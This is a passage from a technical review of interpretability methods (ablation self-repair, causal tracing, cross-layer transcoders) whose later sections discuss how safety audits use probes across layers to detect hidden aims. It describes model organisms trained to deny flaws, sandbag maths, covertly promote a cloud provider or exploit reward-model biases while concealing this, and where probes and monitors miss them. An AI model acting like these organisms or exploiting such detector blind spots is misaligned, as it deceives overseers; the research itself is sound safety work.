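If a token's score is 20, a head's direct effect on it is 2.0, and S/S′ is 1.05, removing the head changes the score by 0.05 × 20 − 1.05 × 2.0 = −1.1. This drop is only slightly more than half the expected 2.0, even though no other component changed its output. The rescaling multiplies every token's score by the same factor, so it can't change the tokens' ranking.

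Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation by removing heads from the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation follows. Replacing a head's output with zeros sometimes raised the score of the correct token. Across models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this number as a rough indication. They recommend holding the normalisation fixed during an ablation and not replacing outputs with zeros, which distorts the size of the residual stream most.

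### Backups and counterweights

Compensation by a later layer can also mean two different things. In the example, layer 20 was inactive until layer 18 was removed. But layer 20 might instead subtract 1.4 whenever layer 18 adds 2.0, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. Removing layer 18 would then remove the subtraction too, and the score would again fall by 0.6. In this case, layer 20 partly cancels layer 18's effect and does not make up for its removal. The ablation correctly measures how much layer 18 changes the output, and the direct effect overstates that change.

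Weakening layer 18 in steps can help distinguish a backup from a counterweight, which removing it completely can't do. A backup might switch on only when the signal gets too weak, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried this gradual approach on four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons gradually from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured how much later components contributed at each step.

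Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The responses were close to linear, and lines fitted to three settings predicted two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This needn't conflict with the earlier 30%, because moving a neuron to its opposite value doesn't have to shrink the residual stream as deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally is the release of counterweights that were active all along. But their evidence comes mostly from one task, and from components selected because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so it can't show how common real backups are elsewhere.

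Later layers also oppose earlier ones when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The next layer almost completely reversed some directions and strengthened others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, an SAE at layer 12 will list some features that are gone by layer 13. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show the pattern, so results from GPT-2 may not carry over to other models.

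To find backup heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the known main heads first, then ranks the remaining heads by how much more their removal matters than it did when the main heads were in place. This recovers the documented backup heads in GPT-2 small. Scores measured on the intact model can miss them, because an idle backup looks the same as an irrelevant head. Not every computation has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, and found no compact replacement in any of the models.

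### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Research on factual knowledge shows that the same difficulty arises when a layer is changed instead of removed. Causal tracing is a method for finding which activations carry a fact. Researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which in one example lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then copy activations from the normal run into the noisy one, at one token and usually several neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

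*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used causal tracing and found that the MLPs in the middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject. It also introduced ROME, which changes the output matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. Edits generalised best at about the same layers that tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm that those MLPs store the facts.

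Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact to a layer predicts how well editing that layer changes the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each fact at nine layers. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still change them by editing layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

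Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer, since edits scored above 96% on average at every other tested layer. That leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

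Both results can hold, partly because the 2022 paper compared averages. Tracing effects and edit quality can both peak in the middle layers on average, even if the layer where a particular fact traces most strongly doesn't indicate where to edit that fact. The two methods also test different things. Suppose the MLPs of layers 16 to 20 together write "Seattle" with a strength of 2.0. An edit that makes layer 6 write "Paris" with a strength of 5.0 leaves "Seattle" in the stream, but later layers read the sum, in which "Paris" is stronger. A successful edit at layer 6 therefore shows that layer 6 can control the answer, not that the original answer came from there. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to store it.

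Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and found that average tracing and editing results across layers had a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. Tracing can also be unstable for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20 for three ways of asking about the Eiffel Tower's location. There also isn't always a good layer to find. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) compared the change an English edit makes in Llama 3.1 8B with the change the same fact would need in Hindi. The layer where the two matched best ranged from 4 to 24 across facts, but choosing it separately for each fact reduced the average mismatch by only about a tenth.

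*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once. It spreads each change over several layers because smaller changes to the weights tend to be more robust. MEMIT first finds the vector that would produce the new answer if it were in the stream at the last of these layers. It then edits the MLPs in order, so that each supplies a roughly equal part of the change, and recalculates after each edit because the edit alters what later layers receive. Spreading an edit over several layers doesn't show that all of them stored the fact, and Hase and colleagues found that spreading edits didn't make tracing a better guide to editing.

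### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, although changing the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting.

The swaps show more about how layers relate. If layer 13 needed what layer 12 wrote, running layer 13 first would remove that input, much as the link-cutting test does. Since swaps do little harm on average, most of what neighbouring middle layers do can't depend heavily on their order. Lad and colleagues suggest that the layers act like an ensemble of shallower networks whose outputs are combined. But an average over ordinary text can hide a few circuits that depend completely on the order of two layers.

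*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and measured how much each later layer's output changed. Layers in the first half depended on each other much more than those in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers computed, but it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. So the late layers seem to make important contributions that are largely independent of one another. Skipping them also had almost no effect on the model's computations for later tokens.

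A variant that cut the link between one pair of layers at a time revealed a few strongly connected pairs, some of them far apart. Models didn't seem to use more layers for harder problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar underuse of depth in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including models trained to reason at length, but calls for better-validated measures of depth.

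If deleting or swapping layers does little harm, that is consistent with the layers working in parallel or repeating each other's work, but it doesn't show that they share features. Layer 60 might raise the score of "Denmark" because of the grammar, while layer 61 raises it because of the topic. Deleting one of them or swapping the two might then do little harm, even though they compute different things and it would be wrong to represent both with a single latent.

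### Removing one feature at one layer

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tests a much smaller intervention, subtracting the vector of one SAE latent at a time from the residual stream. Each latent it tests responds to one particular word. The study covers 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE collection, counting a model's layers once per collection. In 178 of them, removing these latents lowered the score of their word more than removing other latents of similar strength did.

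In the Gemma 2 2B model, removing a latent in the last quarter of the layers lowered its word's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. But across the Gemma models, early removals disrupted what later layers represented 4 to 16 times as much as late removals did. A researcher who looked only at the final score would therefore underestimate the effect of early latents.

The study also measures recovery, the share of latents whose word stays near its original rank after the removal. Recovery was 96–98% for the LlamaScope SAEs and 62–71% for most of the GemmaScope ones. This means that other directions at the same layer also carry the word. Self-repair by later layers cannot explain the recovery, because the study reads the rank at the layer of the removal, before later layers can respond. Recovery also varies with the choice of dictionary. On Gemma 3 1B, it was 91%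 with one SAE collection and 68% with another.

Single-token latents also match better between layers than other latents do, but this doesn't show that persistence is what makes them necessary. The persistence score compares decoder vectors, and the study doesn't test whether removing the most persistent latents does the most damage. Persistence could make a latent more necessary or less. If layer 12's "Denmark" vector stays in the stream, deleting it there removes it from every later layer. If layer 13 writes the same vector again from other information, deleting it at layer 12 may change little. SAEs at the two layers would have similar latents in both cases. A researcher could tell the cases apart by deleting the latent at layer 12 and checking whether its match at layer 13 is still active.

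### What this means for the three views

Self-repair is a good reason to examine several layers together, as researchers who favour joint analysis propose, but it doesn't show that one latent should represent them all. A counterweight responds to what an earlier layer wrote, and people who keep layers separate want to preserve that kind of step. A cross-layer transcoder could represent layer 18's +2.0 and layer 20's −1.4 with a single latent and predict both outputs correctly. The latent wouldn't show that the −1.4 depends on the +2.0, and a researcher who steered with it carelessly would count the subtraction twice.

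Parameter decomposition partly handles redundancy. If two layers each suffice alone, VPD can't mark both as unneeded, since removing both would ruin the output. But its penalty favours keeping as few as possible, so it would probably keep one and leave out the other. The result would describe a sufficient mechanism but wouldn't show that the model has a backup.

### Better experiments

The simplest improvement is to remove two layers separately and then together. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the falls in score after removing each one, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the fall after removing both. The interaction is

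$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

Here are four ways in which two layers could supply a total of 2.0:

| Relation between the layers | $\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_{AB}$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1.0 independently | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Either can supply all 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A adds 1.0, and B adds 1.0 only if A is present | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B adds 2.0 using a feature from A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

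A positive interaction suggests redundancy, and a negative one suggests that one layer depends on the other. An interaction of zero is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with two layers raising the same score for unrelated reasons, so researchers still have to compare the features.

Redundancy can involve more than two components. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), removing certain components one at a time from small networks trained to sort reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1% each. Removing them together reduced it by 25.4%, though this varied widely between training runs. A 40-layer model has 820 spans of one or more consecutive layers, so testing every span is feasible for a few prompts, but it would miss backups in distant layers. The effect of removing a span also needs to be compared with that of an equally large but unrelated change, as in the link-cutting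 test.

Path-specific patching shows how an effect reaches the output. The researcher changes what one component receives from another and holds everything else fixed. In the opening example, removing layer 18's direct contribution changes the score by −2.0, and letting only layer 20 respond to the removal changes it by +1.4. Reporting both numbers with the total of −0.6 shows that layer 18 matters and that layer 20 compensates. The total alone would not show this. The researcher should measure all three with the normalisation held fixed, then measure the total again with the normalisation free to change, so that any rescaling appears as a separate number.

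## What a safety audit misses when it reads one layer

A safety audit is a search for hidden aims, deception or dangerous knowledge in a model. Auditors can question the model, study its training data or read its activations. If they read activations at only one layer, they may reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a 40-layer model has learned to steer customers towards one cloud provider and to deny doing so. The audit could go wrong in four ways:

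- The auditor reads the wrong layer. A probe at layer 8 finds nothing because the model doesn't represent the aim until layer 20.
- The signal is weak everywhere. Several layers each contribute a little, but the reading at any one layer stays below the level that triggers an alarm.
- The auditor counts one mechanism many times. SAEs at ten layers each have a latent for the aim, and the auditor reports ten mechanisms.
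- The auditor clears the model too soon. Nothing shows up at layer 20, so the auditor concludes that there is no hidden aim.

Overcounting mostly wastes time, but a missed aim could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

### Why one layer might be enough

Anything a late layer uses must be in the residual stream in that layer's input, so if a hidden aim affects the answer, an auditor should be able to find it at some layer without combining several. But the aim may be in a form that the auditor's probe can't detect, or the model may already have turned it into something else by the layer the auditor examines. For example, by layer 35, "promote this provider" may have become "say the provider's name", which is also present in honest answers about cloud computing.

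Simple probes have often worked, and the choice of layer can matter little. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 linear deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the tokens, the training facts and the prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC and the layer only 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. On one test set, the usual prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while prompts about lying under pressure gave 0.697.

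However, the Gemma probes came from only three layers, 20, 25 and 31 of 42. The choice of layer would probably have explained more of the variance if the researchers had included layer 2. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo et al., 2025) found that deception probes were near chance in early layers, did best in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. Differences among the layers that work well can be tiny. In *D²-Monitor* (2026), probes for harmful content at layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 of one model had F1 scores between 89.1 and 89.7. Those scores came from a single run on a diffusion model, which may carry more redundant information across layers than other language models do.

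An auditor still has to find the good range of layers, which may differ between models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The best layer was 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small, 25% through Pythia-6.9B, 47% through Pythia-1.4B and 85% through Qwen2.5-7B. These positions don't show how much accuracy an auditor would lose at another layer, since the best layer may be only slightly better than its neighbours.

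Boxo and colleagues also show how easily an auditor could overcount the mechanisms behind deception. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. These are directions a probe can use, and a single mechanism could produce many of them.

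### Comparisons of one layer with several

The clearest evidence for reading several layers comes from detecting misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that Anthropic trained on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain such help, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of successful attacks, and probes on fewer layers consistently missed more. All the probes were linear, so the gain can't come from a more complex kind of classifier, although a probe on more layers has more weights. But harmful instructions are visible in the model's output, so this result doesn't show that reading more layers would reveal an aim the model conceals.

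Other comparisons change more than the number of layers. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts early whether a response will be harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had an F1 score of 73.1, against 59.9 for the best single-layer probe and 60.9 for a last-layer probe. But it also selects a small set of useful features, and on Mistral-7B that selection alone raised the score from 80.0 to 86.7. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) attributes its gains in safety classification mainly to where its probes read, not to their size. Its probes learn which tokens and layers to use, so the gain isn't due to layers alone.

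Combining layers also doesn't guarantee that a weak, spread-out signal will be found. SIREN, a detector that Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built for harmful content, first trains a separate probe on each layer and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. It then multiplies the activations from layer ℓ by

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

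where $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of that layer's probe, and trains one classifier on the neurons from all layers. On average, SIREN did better than language models fine-tuned to detect harmful content, by 86.7 to 83.4 with Qwen3-4B. But if a neuron is too weak for its own layer's probe to select, the final classifier never receives it, even if twenty such neurons together would be informative. The layer with the worst probe gets a weight of zero.

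### Lies about hidden goals

Deliberately flawed models, called model organisms, are closer to what an auditor would look for. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 of them from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some invented citations, some underperformed on maths questions in English, and some secretly assumed the user was a woman. All denied their flaw when asked. The researchers kept only denials in which the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth.

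Cooney and colleagues tested two single-layer probes, choosing the layer by how well it worked on lies the model was prompted to tell. On those lies, the probes had median balanced accuracies (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) of 0.85 and 0.81. On the model organisms, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Poorly placed thresholds explain part of the fall, because both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75. The layer may also have been wrong for lies that come from training, but they didn't test this. They name multi-layer probes as a possible improvement.

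Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, then tried a multi-layer probe on seven of the same kinds of model organism. They trained it on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant knowingly says something false. The probe is a small transformer that reads six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. They also trained linear probes on each of these layers. The table shows the AUROC of both, with a range over the four deepest of the six layers:

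| What the model hides | One layer | Six layers jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours such as inventing citations (four organisms) | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| A belief about the user's gender (two) | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Deliberate failure at maths (one) | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median of all seven | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison on hidden goals. The choice of layer mattered a good deal, changing the median by 0.12. The joint probe beat the best single layer by 0.08. But it also reads every token of the last question and answer, while the linear probes read only one token, and it can detect nonlinear patterns. On the maths organism, the best single layer beat all six together, although the researchers identified that layer only after seeing the results. To isolate the effect of layers, they would have to train the same small transformer on the same tokens from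 one layer at a time.

A much simpler method did about as well as the joint probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". This gave a median AUROC of 0.913 over eight organisms, against 0.908 for the probe.

On a test where agents secretly pursue a second task, joint probes and averages of six single-layer probes usually had similar AUROCs in larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, the largest model tested, where the joint probes reached 0.98 and the average of linear probes reached 0.89. A joint probe caught more than any average on seven of nine models when thresholds were set to give 1% false alarms.

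Probes with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of false answers once a threshold is set. When Kimi K3 answered politically sensitive questions, every type of probe ranked false answers above true ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers then used a slightly simpler score and a threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate on other data. The joint probes caught all the false answers, but the average of linear probes caught only 17% of them.

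### Thirty layers, thirty chances of a false alarm

An auditor who doesn't know which layer to read could put an alarm on each of thirty layers. If each has a 1% false-positive rate and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm on an honest answer is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

To bring the combined false-positive rate back down to 1%, each layer's alarm must have a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, and a threshold that strict misses more real signals. Suppose the scores on honest answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a hidden aim raises the score by 2 at a single layer. If the auditor knows which layer that is, a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate and detects the aim 37% of the time. With thirty alarms, the threshold rises to 3.40, and that layer's alarm detects the aim only 8% of the time.

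Real probes can be even more sensitive to the threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe on layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting when an agent falsified something. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agent was a Gemini model and GLM only processed its transcripts, so the probe could detect signs of falsification in the text but had no access to Gemini's internal representations.

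Alarms at different layers aren't independent, because much of the residual stream is the same from one layer to the next. Thirty alarms together therefore flag fewer honest texts than a calculation that assumes independence predicts. An auditor can measure the actual false-alarm rate by taking each honest text's highest score across all layers and setting one threshold for those scores.

The same overlap limits the benefit of averaging. Suppose n layers carry the same signal, with equally large noise, and the noise at any two layers has a correlation of ρ. Averaging them multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

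$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

Reading ten layers with independent noise would more than triple the ratio. If the noise has a correlation of 0.8 between layers, reading ten improves the ratio by only about 10%, and the auditor in the example would catch the aim 45% of the time instead of 37%. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of layers would improve the ratio by only 12%.

A joint probe can do better than an average because it can subtract one layer from another. Suppose the aim raises the score by 2 at layer 12 but isn't present at layer 11, and the noise at the two layers has a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the reading at layer 11 removes most of the noise and none of the signal:

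| What the auditor uses | Signal-to-noise ratio | Share caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 2.0 | 37% |
| Average of layers 11 and 12 | 1.05 | 10% |
| Layer 12 minus 0.8 × layer 11 | 3.3 | 84% |

Layer 11 contains no trace of the aim, yet reading it as well more than doubles the share caught. A linear probe trained on both layers can learn to use layer 11 this way, but an average of separately trained probes can't. This may be part of why joint probes did better on Kimi K3. But the joint probe depends on the noise staying correlated between the two layers. If the correlation disappeared on a new kind of text, the same threshold would give about 14% false alarms.

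### One model with a hidden objective

Two groups of researchers at Anthropic studied the same model, which had a hidden objective. One group used SAEs and the other used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. For example, it had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even soup recipes. It had also learned not to reveal this objective.

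In 2025, four teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it. Several succeeded, but according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. The game therefore doesn't show whether the SAEs alone would have been enough.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar objective. After they trained the model to resist questioning, it almost never revealed the objective to an automated interrogator. They then used an existing SAE, trained on the original Llama, to examine the 20 latents most active on the token "assistant". One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, across behaviours as different as adding needless decimal places, recommending films and telling users to vote. But in the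 original Llama that latent responds mostly to technical text, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor relying on its usual meaning might have ignored it. The researchers ran no auditing game and don't know whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

The CLT study could trace how the objective affected the original model's answers. The researchers trained a CLT with 10 million latents on ordinary text and the invented documents, without examples of the model's biased responses. One latent that responded to the documents was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. When they suppressed this group of latents, the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

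In the graph for the chocolate soup, latents for the biases promoted "chocolate", but stronger paths ran from ordinary recipe latents and bypassed them. A single latent could not have shown this. The model seemed to have both a general objective and a separate habit of recommending chocolate, so an auditor who found and removed only the general objective might leave the habit in place. But a set of per-layer transcoders might also have shown both paths, and a CLT can leave out steps, as the MIT licence case suggests.

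These studies don't show which method is better for auditing. The teams in the game had to discover the objective, whereas the researchers using the CLT already knew it and looked for related latents. No one appears to have tested auditors on the same model and data, with some limited to one layer and others able to analyse several together.

Current benchmarks suggest that other choices may matter more than how many layers an audit reads. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. The most effective tools had other models write varied prompts for the model being audited. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that white-box methods, which use the model's internals, didn't improve the investigator's results. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit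 than models that learned it from demonstrations, so a method that works on one model organism may not work on another.

### Where a probe's signal comes from

A successful probe doesn't show which layers produced its signal, or whether it detects what the auditor had in mind. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe signals with attribution graphs. They looked for the latents that raised a probe's score, $\theta^\top x_\ell$, rather than the next token's score. Here $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $x_\ell$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$. They used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for two small models and studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, but not deception.

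In Gemma 2 2B, the toxicity score rose most sharply at layer 22 and the truthfulness score at layer 14. In Llama 3.2 1B, the toxicity score rose most sharply at layer 14 and the truthfulness score at layer 1. An auditor who chose a layer based on one property or model could easily choose one that is too early for another property or model.

Palit and colleagues also found that a model can represent something without expressing it in the next token. In Gemma, removing latents that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next token. Removing latents that appeared only in the next token's graph changed every next token but left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing that probe's latents lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the next tokens.

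The graphs can also show that a probe relies on something superficial. Two latents in the first layer, which respond to slurs, expletives and insults about intelligence, accounted for much of the toxicity score. One of the main latents for detecting falsehoods responded to place names, probably because many false statements in the data were about geography, such as "Berlin is the capital of France". A probe that depends on such a latent could be very accurate on that data but useless for catching an agent that lies about its work.

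From about layers 8 to 12 onwards, the graphs for neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their latents. Overlap this high can occur while the circuit is still growing at a steady rate, because the graph for each layer can include everything from earlier layers. If every layer contributed the same number of latents, a graph covering ten layers would share 90% of its latents with one covering nine. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the circuit is complete by then or that studying one later layer is enough.

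Palit and colleagues conclude that early latents form the core of these circuits, but the method could also have produced this result. In the comparison by Lange and colleagues, CLT graphs relied heavily on layers 0 and 1. Repeating the experiment with per-layer transcoders would help show whether the signals really start that early.

### How much a clean result should reassure

Finding nothing at one layer is weak evidence that a model is safe, and reading more layers doesn't always make the evidence strong. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave it the activations from all 64 layers of each model organism at every token. On the organism that deliberately fails at maths, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.80, but it caught 6% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate.

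Changing the conversation helped more. When the researchers asked this organism about its goal with no earlier conversation, their six-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93, using the same six layers, when the previous turn contained a maths question that the model had deliberately failed. The model may represent the goal only when the conversation makes it relevant, in which case no choice of layers would have revealed it in the first test.

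Another of their model organisms promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. For these customers, the six-layer probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. For users on the free tier, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, no more than it would by chance. The researchers suggest that when the model is serving free-tier users, it may not believe it has the goal of promoting the provider.

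Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that such a model has the hidden goal, asks it once, and the probe raises no alarm. If the system prompt described an enterprise customer, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.06}{0.10 \times 0.06 + 0.90 \times 0.98} \approx 0.7\%$$

If it described a free user, 0.98 replaces 0.06 and the probability stays at 10%. The auditor has read six layers without learning anything about how the model treats enterprise customers.

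Auditors can estimate how far to trust a clean result by training a copy of the model to have the aim they are looking for, then checking how often the same probe detects it at the same layers and in the same conversations. This estimate is rough, because an aim that arises by itself in training may look different from one that researchers put there. An ablation with no effect needs the same caution, because self-repair can hide what the removed layer did. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't justify, say, 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

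## What cross-layer methods cost

Most of the non-Anthropic studies described so far that used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applied it to a model with fewer than three billion parameters. One reason is that a CLT is much larger than a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of latents, and the gap widens as models get deeper.

### Counting the weights

Suppose a model has L layers and a residual stream of width d, and a dictionary has m latents at each layer. Every latent has one encoder vector of d numbers. A PLT latent also has one decoder vector, while a CLT latent has between L (at the first layer) and one (at the last). The totals are

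$$N_{PLT} = 2Lmd, \qquad N_{CLT} = Lmd + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,md$$

so the CLT has (L + 3)/4 times as many weights. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B has L = 36, m = 32,768 and d = 4,096. The model itself has about 8.2 billion weights.

| Dictionary for Qwen3-8B | Weights | Relative to the model |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 9.7 billion | 1.2 times |
| CLT whose latents write to at most five layers | 27.6 billion | 3.4 times |
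| Full CLT | 94.2 billion | 11.5 times |

Training a CLT takes several times as much memory as storing its weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that they could store the weights in 16 bits each, but training usually became unstable unless they stored the optimiser's two running averages for each weight in 32 bits each. That makes ten bytes per weight, or about 940 gigabytes for the full CLT, which would need twelve 80-gigabyte GPUs even before counting activations. Researchers can train PLTs one layer at a time, and a single layer's PLT needs under 3 gigabytes.

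Letting each latent write only to its own layer and the next four would remove 71% of the CLT's weights. A feature that all 36 layers strengthen would then need eight latents, compared with one in a full CLT and 36 in a set of PLTs. Lange and colleagues proposed such a limit to improve faithfulness. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list its effect on performance as an open question.

Incremental cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which were tested on GPT-2, are another way to save weights. Each latent has one encoder and one decoder vector per layer, and its activation at a layer is the sum of its encoders' contributions up to that layer. This takes no more arithmetic than a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of latents. The incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with a similar number of weights. With an added linear connection at each layer, they did about as well as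 full CLTs.

### Training time

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million latents and a billion tokens of text, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and the larger run has three times as many tokens, 2.5 times as many latents and about 2.4 times as many weights per latent. It has more weights per latent because the 9B model is wider and has 42 layers instead of 26.

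Each estimate covers a single run, but finding good settings can take longer than the final training. Shabalin and Piotrowski used about 140 GPU-hours on the newer H200 to train five transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 4B. They used about 300 hours for training runs and sweeps on a single layer.

CLTs also put more load on the connections between GPUs. When researchers divide the latents among many GPUs, each GPU computes its own latents' contribution to the prediction, and the GPUs then sum the results. Each contribution is one vector per token for a PLT, but one per token for every layer for a CLT. In Anthropic's setup, each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic for both, but a CLT needs L times as much network traffic.

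A CLT can still be worth using if it needs fewer latents. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer latents to reach a given level of performance. To match PLTs in number of weights, a CLT must have (L + 3)/4 times fewer latents. That is a factor of 5 for Anthropic's 18-layer research model, which has 17 MLPs, about 4 for GPT-2, almost 10 for Qwen3-8B, and 21 for a model with 80 layers. So an advantage in a shallow model may disappear in a deep one, unless features in the deep model also span more layers.

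Most of the arithmetic can be skipped, because an inactive latent adds nothing to the prediction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this, so that arithmetic grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square, though the number of weights still grew with the square. The collection includes SAEs, PLTs and four-layer crosscoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion.

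To save more time, McDougall and colleagues initialized each multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones. They copied latents layer by layer, skipping any that closely matched one already copied. In one crosscoder, the decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their initial directions throughout training. But a feature too weak for any single-layer dictionary to capture has no latent to copy, so this initialization may make it harder to find the features that joint training is meant to recover.

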